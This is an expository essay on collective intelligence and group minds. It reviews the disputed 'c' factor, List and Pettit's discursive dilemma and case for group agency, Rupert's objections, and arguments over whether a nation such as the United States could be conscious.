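In 2017, the psychologists Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor explaining much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. They pointed to low and even negative correlations between some tasks. They also used simulations to show that differences between individual members could account for most of what the group scores had in common.

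Graf and colleagues came to an even more negative conclusion. Their pooled correlations between types of task averaged 0.001, and a model with a single factor fitted badly. *g versus c*, a later review by Rowe and colleagues (2021), drew on largely the same studies but found that 163 of 171 correlations were positive. Graf and colleagues had adjusted the correlations for whether teams met in person, online or both, and weighted them by sample size. These choices probably account for much of the difference, so the dispute is probably in part about how to combine the results. A later article by Graf-Drasch and colleagues was less sweeping and, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro summarise it, concluded that a single factor does apply to well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but not to tasks that involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests.

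*g versus c* also examines whether *c* predicts performance on tasks outside the test. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that the team with the higher *c* will beat another at a new task about 58 per cent of the time (53 to 63 per cent across the confidence interval). Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not be a good guide to any particular task.

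In the same review, members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 with the outside tasks. This seems to favour *c*, but three earlier meta-analyses of a larger literature had found a correlation of about 0.28 between average intelligence and group performance. By that figure, *c* has no advantage over choosing intelligent members. Rowe and colleagues also think the comparison is unfair to individual intelligence, because individuals and groups took different tests. An average can also hide important differences between teams. A team with scores of 130, 115 and 100 has the same average as one with 116, 115 and 114, but may work quite differently.

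They also criticise the size and independence of the studies. Only about a fifth of the samples were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.26 reliably. Up to late 2019, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues doesn't settle this, because all 22 of its studies came from their own research programme, and only about half had been published.

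The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta offered the simplest alternative, that smart groups are groups of smart people. In their studies, the members' average intelligence accounted for more than 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Woolley replies that studies with such results use too many tasks that depend on individual skill. She adds that the number of factors a study finds depends on whether its test includes every type of task and whether more than one member can enter answers at a time.

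Her reply is reasonable, since a group test made up of ordinary intelligence-test items will reward individual intelligence. But it also implies that the factor is partly a feature of the test, if it appears only with the right mix of tasks and the right way of entering answers. Woolley and her collaborators have probably shown that, on their own battery, teams differ in a way that carries over from one task to another, but they have not shown that this difference is as general among teams as *g* is among individuals.

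### Who has the ability

Even a reliable factor would not show what produces it. *g versus c* mentions a meta-analysis of 138 studies that found a general factor for the quality of teamwork, which had a correlation of 0.27 with team performance. That is almost the same as the figure for *c*, but the teamwork factor can be described without referring to intelligence. The ability might also belong to one person. If Asha solves every problem while Ben and Carol watch, the team will do consistently well, and its *c* will measure Asha's ability.

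A group can even have a high score without its members ever meeting. In one experiment that Rowe and colleagues describe, people took an intelligence test separately. Researchers then formed imaginary groups from them and scored each group on its members' most common answer to each question. The individuals' average IQ was 122, but groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. A correct answer is likely to win the vote if the people who don't know it choose different wrong answers. The higher score is real, but it describes the combined answers and doesn't show that 12 strangers formed a new mind.

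A factor such as *c* describes differences between groups, so it couldn't show how any one group works, even if the critics were wrong about everything else. If cars with powerful engines also had good brakes and comfortable seats, because expensive cars have all three, a factor analysis would give each car a score for general quality. The score would be useful to a buyer, but general quality is not a part that a mechanic could find under the bonnet. To learn how a team solves problems, researchers have to examine what its members do, which the transactive model is at least meant to describe.

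### A requirement for any system

Pranav Gupta, Woolley and colleagues (2025) have since applied their theory beyond human teams. They hold that intelligence in any biological, technological or hybrid system "requires the fulfillment of certain memory, attention, and reasoning functions" (quoted in Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, 2026).

This is hard to deny if the functions are broad enough. A system that solves many different problems has to keep some information, decide what to deal with and choose what to do about it. But that is close to a definition of solving many problems, so it wouldn't tell an engineer much about how to build such a system.

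The claim is more informative if the functions are the ones in the transactive model, but it is also easier to doubt. Bee swarms choose nests without any bee knowing what the other bees know. Gupta and Woolley could answer that choosing nests is only one task, and that they define collective intelligence as solving a wide range of problems. Teams of software programs are also a difficulty for the claim, because programs that never get bored don't need anything to keep them trying, so the function that Woolley measures by effort would be needed much less. The claim could still hold if "reasoning" meant choosing goals, but then effort would be the wrong measure.

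Even if all three functions are necessary for intelligence, they may not be sufficient, just as memory was not enough to make the whiteboard intelligent. A parcel depot might have software that records which drivers can handle which vans, sends each new parcel to the driver with the lightest load, and drops the least urgent deliveries when staff are short. The depot then remembers, allocates and sets priorities in roughly the sense the model requires, and may even do so better than a human manager. We would not normally conclude that it has beliefs about parcels, let alone conscious experience.

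Hemmatian and colleagues use the three functions more modestly, as a vocabulary for comparing groups of people, groups of AI agents and groups that contain both. Differences in memory or attention between people and programs may change how a mixed group behaves, and a common vocabulary makes it easier to ask which findings about human groups also apply to the other two kinds. This use is sensible and requires only the processing claim. Woolley similarly proposes testing an AI system by how much it improves the memory, attention and reasoning of the human team it joins. A system could pass without understanding the work or caring whether the team finished, for example by noticing that one member has too much work and suggesting that another take some of it.

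Hemmatian and colleagues define a network's collective cognition as its "capacity to pursue, as a unit, the goal for which it was assembled". By this definition, the goal can come entirely from whoever assembled the group, as it did when psychologists sat three strangers in front of a checkers program. The agency claim requires a group with aims of its own, but these experiments tested how well teams reached goals that somebody else had set. Most of the teams broke up when the session ended.

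## Committees, companies and the case for group agents

Courts, committees and companies seem more likely to have aims of their own than three strangers who meet for an afternoon. They can outlast their members, they record their decisions, and other people expect them to stand by those decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some of these groups are agents. Their argument starts with a puzzle about voting that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges.

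### Three judges and a contract

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
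| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court finds, by two votes to one on each question, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. List and Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma.

The court can avoid contradicting itself by voting on fewer questions. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins. If they vote only on the contract and the breach, and let the verdict follow from those votes, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. The judges' opinions are the same either way, so the result depends on the procedure.

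A group can even reach a verdict that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will favour buying the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three workers, Greta, Hamid and Joan.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Buy the guard? |
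|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hamid | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joan | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote only on the first three questions, the company buys the guard even though every worker opposes it. Unanimous opposition requires an unusual pattern of opinions, but opposition from most of the workers does not. Three people can answer three questions in 64 ways that make "yes" win on each, and in 42 of them, most of the workers would personally vote against the guard.

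The problem can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide, whatever most members think.

### Why a better voting rule won't help

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule, however clever, can meet all of the following demands. The rule has to work for any consistent set of opinions the members might hold. It has to give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way, so that two propositions with equal support get the same answer. Finally, the group, like its members, must take a position on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted.

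The contract case shows why these demands conflict. It involves three propositions: that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that these two things are not both true. Each has the support of two judges, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If the court accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it has rejected "not both" and must therefore accept "both", which implies that there was a valid contract, a proposition it has also rejected.

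The proof extends to larger courts. If we add one judge who accepts both the contract and the breach and another who denies both, each of the three propositions gains one supporter, so their support remains equal. In a court with an even number of judges, half may accept "both" and half "not both", and no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them.

A group can still avoid contradictions if it gives something up. If its members' opinions line up from left to right, with the supporters of each proposition all on one side of its opponents, then majority voting by an odd number of people won't produce contradictions. The group adopts the views of the person in the middle. But nobody can guarantee that opinions will line up. The group could also let one person decide, and List and Pettit think that boards of directors have a limited version of this power in many companies. Or it could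 accept a proposition only with a very large majority. With *k* questions, the majority must be greater than (*k* − 1)/*k* to rule out contradictions. For the three questions in the contract case, this means more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree and the court would decide nothing.

Voting only on the premises gives up equal treatment of propositions, since members vote on some and deduce the rest. It works well if everyone agrees on which propositions are the premises. People often disagree about this, because one person may start from a proposition that another would only accept as a conclusion. For example, Joan might be surer that the company shouldn't buy the guard than she is about any of the three reasons.

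### From voting to agency

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a group must sometimes overrule its members on particular questions to pursue its purposes consistently. They conclude that the group's judgment on a proposition can't generally be a function of what its members think about that proposition alone, and has to depend on their judgments about many propositions at once.

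Suppose instead that all three workers think the danger is serious and the loss bearable, but that the guard wouldn't work. They all oppose buying it, as before, but this time the company opposes it too. So to predict what the company will do, we need to know what the workers think about the other three questions, not just whether they favor buying the guard.

List and Pettit argue that a company can hold a view that none of its members holds, and that it may do so for good reason. They don't find this mysterious, because the members' opinions and the procedure for combining them determine the company's judgment.

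According to Rupert, their book *Group Agency* (2011) defines an agent as something that has states that represent the world, states that motivate action, and an ability to combine the two in acting on the world. The workers' company seems to qualify, because it has a recorded view about the danger and a policy of protecting its workers where it can afford to, and it buys the guard as a result.

The voting puzzle is only part of the argument that the company is an agent. A pollster could ask three strangers the same questions about the contract and get the same pattern of answers, with the same gap between the premises and the conclusion. Nobody would think the strangers had become an agent. The company differs because its members stick to the result and act on it, so the case for its agency depends on what happens after the vote.

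It is also unclear how many real groups work this way. Alexander and Morley argue in *Accounting for groups* (2021) that we can't naturally read List and Pettit's conditions as descriptions of groups. Committee members usually talk before they vote, and some change their minds. If Hamid persuades Joan that the danger is slight, there is no longer a majority for every premise, so the dilemma disappears.

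List also has an argument that doesn't depend on voting. Our best theories of how firms behave in markets attribute beliefs and desires to the firms, and we should normally accept that the things in our best scientific theories exist. Rupert objects, as he does to group memory, that the "beliefs" in such a theory may not be the same kind of thing as a person's. A person's beliefs interact with hope, fear, perception, memory and dreams, while a model of a firm's decisions typically covers only a small part of this. A firm may well behave as if it preferred higher profits, but it doesn't go on dates or look after its children, and Rupert thinks such differences could matter to psychology.

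### Making sense of a company

In 2002 the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen used Dennett's intentional stance to argue that some organisations are agents because we can predict much of their behaviour by treating them as rational.

The obvious worry, as with Dennett's lectern, is that the stance is too easy to adopt. Tollefsen, reviewing Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition*, answers that making sense of people involves much more than occasionally guessing what they will do next. We build long accounts of why they acted, and we hold them to their reasons. She says that attributing a belief to a lectern is no more an example of this than swinging a golf club is of playing golf. She suspects that if a group had no unified point of view, we would soon get stuck trying to explain its behaviour in detail, for example to find out whether it was legally to blame for something. Her *Interpreting Organizations*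 describes such a point of view as one from which an agent deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility.

This test distinguishes two versions of the workers' company. Suppose a safety inspector asks why the company bought the guard. Greta can answer on its behalf that the danger was serious, the guard works and the company could afford it. This is a good explanation, although nobody in the company, including Greta, believes all of it. Now suppose a majority accepted each premise, but the company then voted separately on the guard and rejected it. Greta would have to tell the inspector that the danger was serious, the guard would have worked and the company could have afforded it, but that it decided not to buy it. The workers hold the same opinions in both versions, but only in the first does the company have a point of view that the inspector can make sense of.

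Huebner agrees that successful interpretation is important, but he wants to know what makes it successful. He thinks an individual mind is a kind of corporate body, made up of simpler parts that each do a limited job. These parts are made of still simpler ones, down to parts that an on/off switch could replace. In his view, a group has a mind if it is organised in the same way and pursues goals flexibly.

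*Macrocognition* (2014) denies that there is a group mind in three sorts of case. The first is an organisation that a few powerful people have set up to achieve their own goals, since its members are their tools. Wringe, in another review of the book, says that Huebner excludes the wartime Manhattan Project because its organisation served the aims of its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer. Huebner also excludes behaviour that arises from individuals following simple rules, as when termites build a nest. Finally, he excludes groups whose supposed abilities are the same in kind as their members' and no more sophisticated. For example, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded, traders sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it, but only Morton Thiokol's shares kept falling sharply through the day. The journalist James Surowiecki took this as the stock market's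 judgment that Morton Thiokol was responsible. Huebner thinks that the traders' own judgments explain the fall.

A group that avoids these exclusions still needs many specialised units. The units have to combine their results into larger representations through local connections and a limited shared language, without following most of one another's work. Huebner suggests that a crime scene investigation team may come close. One specialist might examine the blood and another the fingerprints, and the team builds an account of the crime from both. He makes a similar suggestion about large research groups in particle physics, but not about molecular biology. He also allows that a honeybee colony may have a minimal mind, without beliefs or desires.

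Huebner's test is much harder to pass than List and Pettit's. The workers' company fails it because its judgment that the danger is serious is the same kind of judgment as Greta's and no more sophisticated. Huebner thinks any account that builds a group's attitudes out of its members' attitudes will have this problem, because the members' attitudes already explain what the group does.

Wringe doubts that the test needs to be so strict. If concepts like belief and intention exist mainly to help us interpret and deal with one another, then someone dealing with one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories might sensibly have treated it as an agent, regardless of whose goals it served. This is a good reason for treating a laboratory as if it had intentions. Whether it is also a reason to think the laboratory has them depends on whether having an intention involves more than being worth treating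 that way.

### Does Microsoft's mind do anything?

Huebner's worry that the members alone account for what a group does resembles an argument Rupert had already made against group minds in general. Rupert begins *Against Group Cognitive States* with the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" and asks what such an intention would explain. Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. She receives a job offer letter, and later an office key and a salary. Each member of the hiring committee voted for her, and somebody sent the letter. What these people thought, did and said to each other, together with the letters and files they used, seems to explain everything that happened, which would leave nothing for an intention of Microsoft's own to explain.

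Rupert argues that if nobody can show that group mental states explain anything that can't be explained without them, and we have no independent reason to believe in them, we should tentatively conclude that they don't exist. He accepts that new evidence could change this conclusion.

Rupert has two replies to Goldstone and Gureckis's point that the same reasoning would replace individual minds with neurons. First, we each have evidence from our own case that we have mental states, even if we are often wrong about the details. Second, and more importantly, psychology describes patterns that neuroscience can express only very awkwardly, since many different physical states may underlie the same belief. This gives us a reason to accept minds in general, but not to add another mind where the ones we already accept explain the facts.

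Facts about Microsoft's employees could make the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" true, so its truth wouldn't require Microsoft itself to have an intention. Rupert compares it with a sentence based on the 2000 US census, that the average American family consists of 3.14 people, which can be true although no family has 3.14 members.

Another suggestion is that a company has a mind simply because it is organised in the right way, just as a stone has a mass because its parts have mass. This would hold whether or not the mind or mass of the whole adds anything to the causes at work. Rupert answers that companies are not organised like individual minds. When a person warns the police by flipping a light switch, the chain of actions ends in an arm movement, whereas a company's chain ends with an employee, who has a mind as well as an arm. He admits that a fully automated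 factory might be an exception.

Rupert also considers how animals divide themselves between feeding sites. When 80 per cent of the food is at one site and 20 per cent at another, they often split in nearly the same proportions, as if the group had solved a problem. But a single great tit also divides its visits between sites according to how much food it has found at each, so a hundred of them will spread out in these proportions without any further group process.

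Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that explanations without group minds are simpler. They point out that Microsoft's intention would be the same kind of thing as a person's, so it wouldn't add a new kind of thing. They argue that it wouldn't increase the number of mental states either, because that number is already unlimited. A chief executive who intends to develop one new system, for example, also intends to develop fewer than two, fewer than three and so on. Explanations in terms of the group can also be shorter. We could say that the company retrieved something from its long-term memory instead of describing how an employee finds a file on a hard drive, reads it and tells her colleagues.

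The argument about numbers would also let us credit every chair in the building with beliefs, since doing so adds no objects to the count. Counting believers would be fairer, and Microsoft would add one to that total.

Sprevak and Statham's argument from the company's structure is better. Anyone who explains how Microsoft develops software has to describe its departments, rules and records, whether or not they believe in group minds. If Microsoft's mind is just this organisation under another name, it adds nothing that Rupert hasn't already accepted. The argument then depends on whether the organisation is enough like a mind to be called one. Sprevak and Statham assume for the sake of argument that it is, but Rupert doubts it.

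### Explaining one decision in two ways

The strongest reply to Rupert is that a description of individuals can miss a stable pattern. The workers' decision to buy the guard is a good test of this reply because we know everything that contributed to the decision.

If three workers each answer yes or no to three questions, there are 512 possible combinations of answers, and 64 of them lead the company to buy the guard. "The company thinks the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable" describes what these 64 have in common. Someone who lists Greta's, Hamid's and Joan's answers describes only one of them, and may not notice that the company would have done the same if Greta and Hamid had swapped opinions.

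When the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker raised the question of patterns, Rupert answered that a pattern in a group doesn't require a new kind of explanation if it is a straightforward combination of things of the same kind. That seems right about the guard. The 64 combinations are the ones in which "yes" gets at least two votes on each question, and anybody who knows the procedure can recognise them without supposing that the company thinks anything.

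The group description gives better predictions over a longer period. Suppose ten years later all three workers have retired. Their successors privately think the danger is slight, but they have a rule of following recorded decisions until they formally overturn them. When deciding whether to pay for safety training, they read in the minutes that the danger is serious, and they pay. Anyone who predicted their decision from their private opinions instead of the company's recorded view would have been wrong.

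Rupert can explain this too, because he allows the individual account to include written records and what people know about them. The new workers know the rule, have read the minutes and expect one another to comply. This account predicts the training just as well. Unlike the other account, it also predicts that the company's "belief" will probably not last long once the workers discover that they all disagree with it.

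The company's insurer may nevertheless have good reason to rely on the group description, since it can ask for the minutes but can't easily find out what each worker thinks. On Dennett's account of belief, this may be enough to give the company some beliefs. But if a group agent must have a mind that explains something its members' minds and records don't, this case provides no evidence of group agency. The company has a consistent policy that can differ from what all its workers think, which is more than the navigation team had. However, the workers' votes and their respect for the rules fully explain how the policy arose and why it lasts.

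### Legal persons and blame

In many countries a company is a legal person, which means that it can own property, sign contracts and go to court. This is not evidence that it has a mind, because a company can be registered as a legal person even if it has no staff, plans or meetings. Conversely, laws that allowed slavery denied many of the rights of legal persons to people who obviously had minds.

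Responsibility is more difficult to assign. Suppose the company later considers removing the guard, and the workers again vote only on the premises. Every worker opposes removing it, but the procedure still leads to its removal, and somebody is electrocuted. It seems harsh to put all the blame on workers who each thought the guard should stay. List and Pettit argue that, in some cases, the blame we can fairly assign to the members adds up to less than the act deserves, so there must be a group agent to bear the rest.

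Rupert replies that our intuitions about blame are not evidence in cognitive science, which can only try to explain why we have them. There may also be no blame left over after we blame the workers, who kept a procedure that could produce a result none of them wanted and didn't stop it when it did. A court can still order the company to compensate the victim's family, because the company has the money and the order gives its workers a reason to be more careful. Neither reason requires the company to have a mind. If moral blame does require one, we would have to show that the company has a mind before we could blame it, and our wish to blame somebody is not evidence that it does.

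## Whether a nation could be conscious

Philosophers who say companies have beliefs and goals rarely say that companies feel anything. Schwitzgebel (2014) wrote in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that he knew of no major writer on group attitudes who explicitly endorsed literal group consciousness. Much of the debate about whether groups have experiences grew out of a dispute over whether functionalism is true, in which Ned Block used an imaginary group as a counterexample.

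### A billion people with radios

*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) identifies Block's target as Turing-machine functionalism, which holds that a table can describe a mind. For each internal state and input, the table lists what the system does and which state it enters next. On this view, being in pain is just being in a state with the right place in the right table.

A real mind's table would be enormous, but a tiny one shows the idea. Suppose C stands for calm and S for sore.

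| Letter on the screen | Signal from the body | What the body does | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Pinch | Says "ouch" | S |
| C | None | Nothing | C |
| S | Pinch | Pulls away | S |
| S | None | Rubs its arm | C |

Four people could run this table for an artificial body. All four watch the screen, and each handles one row. If the screen shows C and somebody pinches the body, the person with the top row makes the body say "ouch" and changes the letter to S. None of the four has to be in pain, or even know that the job has anything to do with pain.

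In *The China Brain*, Block imagines that the government of China converts to functionalism and agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion people receive two-way radios that connect them with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display letters that everyone in the country can see. Block supposes this system could be functionally equivalent to you. But Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, quote his conclusion that there is "prima facie doubt" about whether it has qualitative states, such as the way a pain feels.

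If functionalism is true, anything with your functional organisation has your mental states. The nation has that organisation for an hour. If it feels nothing, functionalism is false. *Functionalism and qualia* explains that Block calls this fault "liberalism" because the theory attributes mental properties to things that lack them.

Block's example is not meant to show that no group could be conscious, or that consciousness isn't physical. A materialist can accept his conclusion and say that consciousness depends on brain tissue as well as on organisation. The example is also compatible with the processing claim, since the nation would obviously be processing information.

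Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. They estimated that the number of people required for an adequate table would have at least 30 million zeros, because the table must have a row for every combination of inputs. An eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, and even if each could only be on or off, the number of combinations would be about 30 million digits long. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuitions about it may be worthless.

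This is a good objection to the table, but the people could imitate nerve cells instead. The brain has about 100 billion of them, so each of a billion people could imitate 100. Most of us would probably still doubt that the nation felt anything, which suggests that our doubt doesn't come from the size of the crowd.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel thinks we should distrust this kind of doubt. He starts from materialism, the view that we are conscious because the matter we are made of is organised in the right way, and asks what else a materialist should count as conscious.

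Most materialists would say that rabbits, which are biologically similar to us, are conscious, and that intelligent aliens would be too, even if their bodies worked quite differently. Schwitzgebel invents two alien species. Supersquids keep most of their brains in a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while the parts communicate by light signals. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of nerve cells. Antheads think roughly ten times more slowly than we do, hold political office and love Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who he was. If both species would be conscious, a conscious being doesn't have to be in one piece, and its parts can be animals with nervous systems of their own.

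Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually mention when they explain what is special about brains.

| Feature | Examples from the United States |
|---|---|
| Processing a lot of information | People constantly see, hear and respond to what others have done |
| Pursuing goals flexibly | It responded to the attack by Al Qaeda, and its army goes round mountains |
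| Monitoring itself | The Census Bureau counts the population, and the Pentagon keeps track of the army |
| Representing itself to others | The State Department announces the country's position |
| Dealing with others of its kind | It threatens some countries and cooperates with others |
| A history that gives its representations meaning | It has long interacted with the world around it |

Schwitzgebel also estimates how much information people in the United States exchange. A brain with 100 billion nerve cells and about 1,000 connections per cell has 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. If we count one three-hundredth of what stimulates those cells as information from other people, we get 10¹⁴ again. Schwitzgebel chose that fraction, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But he doesn't need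 a match, since a mouse has fewer than 100 million nerve cells and may well be conscious. He also accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a gigantic download would not be conscious.

The argument is least secure where it moves from rabbits and alien antheads to less intelligent groups. We believe that rabbits are conscious largely because their brains resemble ours. We would believe it of antheads because they behave like us and tell us how they feel. The United States has no brain of its own and doesn't tell us how it feels. Schwitzgebel tries to connect these cases with squidbits, which have the scattered nervous system of a supersquid and the intelligence of a rabbit. He says that whatever justifies attributing consciousness to rabbits also justifies attributing it to squidbits. But squidbits don't have a rabbit's biology and can't talk as antheads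 do, so someone could be confident about rabbits and antheads and undecided about squidbits.

Schwitzgebel could answer that even if the evidence comes from two sources, rabbits and antheads must share something that makes them conscious. Antheads lack nerve cells and rabbits lack speech, which leaves information processing, flexible pursuit of goals and the other features in the table. His argument then depends mainly on the premise that these features, described this loosely, are enough for consciousness. François Kammerer agrees, in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), that most plausible forms of materialism have to treat some degree of functional and behavioural complexity as sufficient. How complex, and in what way, is the same question of grain that arose for memory. An army, for example, goes round a mountain as a rabbit does, but only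 because its soldiers can see the mountain.

### No minds inside minds

One way to deny that the United States is conscious is to hold that no conscious being can have conscious parts. In 1965, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that nothing capable of feeling pain divides into parts that can each feel pain. This would let functionalists deny that the China brain feels pain, since the people of China can feel pain. But Schwitzgebel points out that Putnam's only argument for the rule was that he wanted to avoid treating swarms of bees as single pain-feelers.

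Block noticed that Putnam's rule also has an odd consequence. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each took over the work of one nerve cell. You would behave as before and go on saying you were conscious, but according to the rule you would feel nothing.

Kammerer defends his own principle for denying that the United States is conscious. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that he doubts the principle excludes every existing group. He also objects that it seems ad hoc and makes a group's consciousness depend on structural details inside its members.

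Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a more systematic rule. In this theory, consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information, even in a photodiode, which might have a single bit's worth. Where one such system is part of another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious.

Suppose the theory's measure of integration is 100 for each citizen of a small country and 2 for the country as a whole. The theory then implies that the citizens are conscious and the country isn't. If the country's elections became so elaborate that its figure rose to 101, the citizens would all lose consciousness. Schwitzgebel points out that at some point a single postal vote would be enough to cause this, although the voters would go on talking and behaving as before.

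According to Schwitzgebel, Tononi defends the rule by appealing to simplicity, with some support from the apparent absurdity of two people forming a group mind by talking. Absurdity is a weak reason for someone who allows that a photodiode might be conscious. The rule is also useful because, without it, the theory could imply that a whole brain, the same brain minus one cell and countless other overlapping parts each have separate experiences. *Integrated information theory* explains that the theory starts with experience and works towards the mechanisms behind it, so it has to specify which mechanism goes with which experience. This gives the rule more independent support than Putnam's has, but only for people who already accept the theory.

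Christian List defends the agency claim with Pettit but rejects the experience claim. In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), he uses integrated information theory to argue, tentatively, that group agents are not conscious. The workers' company from the last section shows why the theory suits this argument. Cells in Greta's brain affect one another all the time, whereas she, Hamid and Joan exchange some sentences at a meeting and go back to work. The company therefore probably integrates much less information than any of them does.

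This reply isn't ad hoc, because the theory it relies on applies the same measure to brains and companies. But that theory is disputed, and the reply also depends on how companies happen to work. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that List rules out group consciousness too quickly. It argues that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though their experience would probably be very unlike their members'.

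Others reply that something consciousness requires is missing from the way a nation works. Andy Clark used Otto's notebook to argue that the mind extends beyond the head, but he did not extend that argument to consciousness, which he has suggested requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between nerve cells. Schwitzgebel answers that this would exclude an alien whose signals took hours to cross its planet-sized body, however intelligently it behaved. Fred Dretske suggested that a nation's representations depend on other conscious beings, as Ludwig might say the "225" in the ship's log does. Schwitzgebel replies that citizens are parts of the nation, not outside users of it, so the comparison with an instrument may not hold.

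David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that perhaps a conscious being's abilities must come mainly from how its parts interact, not from abilities the parts already have. This principle fits the army and the mountain better. If two small people steered a mammoth from inside its hump while talking to each other, we could plausibly deny that the mammoth was conscious, though both drivers were. This judgment supports the principle and doesn't depend on any claim about nations.

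Schwitzgebel objects that a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and then inform the rest of the rabbit, and that some theories say our own minds work this way. He adds that 300 million people exchange vastly more information than two drivers. These are fair objections to a strict version of the principle. Still, a soldier can see a mountain, understand what it is and plan a way round it without the rest of the country, and no part of the rabbit's visual system is nearly as self-sufficient. Chalmers's suggestion seems the most promising reply, but nobody has yet said how much of a being's ability must come from the interaction.

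### How people talk about a company's feelings

Block's argument relies on our reluctance to think that a group feels anything, so it matters how widely people share that reluctance. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked American volunteers to rate sentences about companies from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). *Scientific American* gives "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" as an example. The average ratings appear in Bryce Huebner's doctoral thesis, *Distributing cognition* (2008).

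| Thoughts and aims | Rating | Experiences | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 6.6 | Experiencing a sudden urge | 4.7 |
| Wanting | 6.6 | Experiencing great joy | 3.7 |
| Intending | 6.3 | Vividly imagining | 2.7 |
| Believing | 6.1 | Getting depressed | 2.5 |
| Knowing | 5.2 | Feeling excruciating pain | 2.1 |

Ratings were much lower when the wording included "feeling". Saying that a company was upset scored 5.3, but saying that it was feeling upset scored 1.9. For regret, the ratings were 6.1 without "feeling" and 2.8 with it.

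Knobe and Prinz concluded that people will attribute thoughts but not experiences to companies. Sytsma and Machery object that companies also behave differently from people, never wincing or limping, for example, and that this could explain the low ratings. In another of Knobe and Prinz's studies, people readily agreed that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad (5.6, against 1.8 for Acme), but the chair could also plan, make requests and complain when nobody carried them out.

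Adam Arico and colleagues tested whether people are speaking loosely when they attribute thoughts to a company. They asked 67 people to rate how literal some sentences were, from 1 (figurative) to 7 (literal). "Some corporations want lower taxes" scored 6.12, not significantly different from the 6.21 for the same sentence about millionaires. "Microsoft feels sad when it loses customers" scored only 3.25.

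Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian surveyed people in the United States and Hong Kong and again found them more willing to attribute thoughts than experiences to groups. The Americans also thought it considerably more acceptable to attribute mental states to individuals than to groups, but Huebner reports no similar difference in Hong Kong. He suggests that culture may partly shape people's willingness to attribute minds to groups. The survey doesn't show that people in Hong Kong generally believe companies are conscious, because someone can find a sentence acceptable without holding a theory about what companies feel.

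All these studies measure how people use words for mental states. Their ratings can't settle which groups are conscious, because then whether a company had feelings might depend on which side of the Pacific its head office was on. People also use such words very freely. When Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres showed people groups of shapes moving together on a screen, nearly everyone described what the groups were trying to do. The groups had no aims, so a tendency to describe something in mental terms can't show that it has a mind.

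The results have some bearing on Block's argument, because his doubt about the China brain is weaker evidence against functionalism if it is partly a product of culture. But the surveys asked about ordinary companies, and someone could find it natural to say that Microsoft is sad and still doubt that a nation linked by radio would feel pain.

### Goals without experience

List thinks his conclusion affects the normative status of group agents. Suppose the workers' company has goals but no experiences. It might still have obligations, since it could make a promise, understand what that required (in whatever sense companies understand things), and break it. But many philosophers think that only a being with experiences can fare well or badly. If they are right, closing the company can't harm it, though the closure may well harm Greta, Hamid and Joan, who need the work. Any rights we give the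 company would ultimately be for the benefit of people like them.

Somebody who thinks that fulfilling a goal is good in itself, whether or not anyone feels it, could disagree. The company's goal is to expand, so on this view failure is bad for the company as well as for its workers. But group goals are easy to create. Greta, Hamid and Joan could found ten clubs in an afternoon, each with rules for voting on its aims and sticking to them. If each club's aims mattered as much as a person's, the three workers would have greatly increased their moral claims on everybody else just by founding clubs. A defender of the view could give the clubs' goals very little weight, but would then need to explain why, and the simplest explanation is that nothing feels better or worse for a club.

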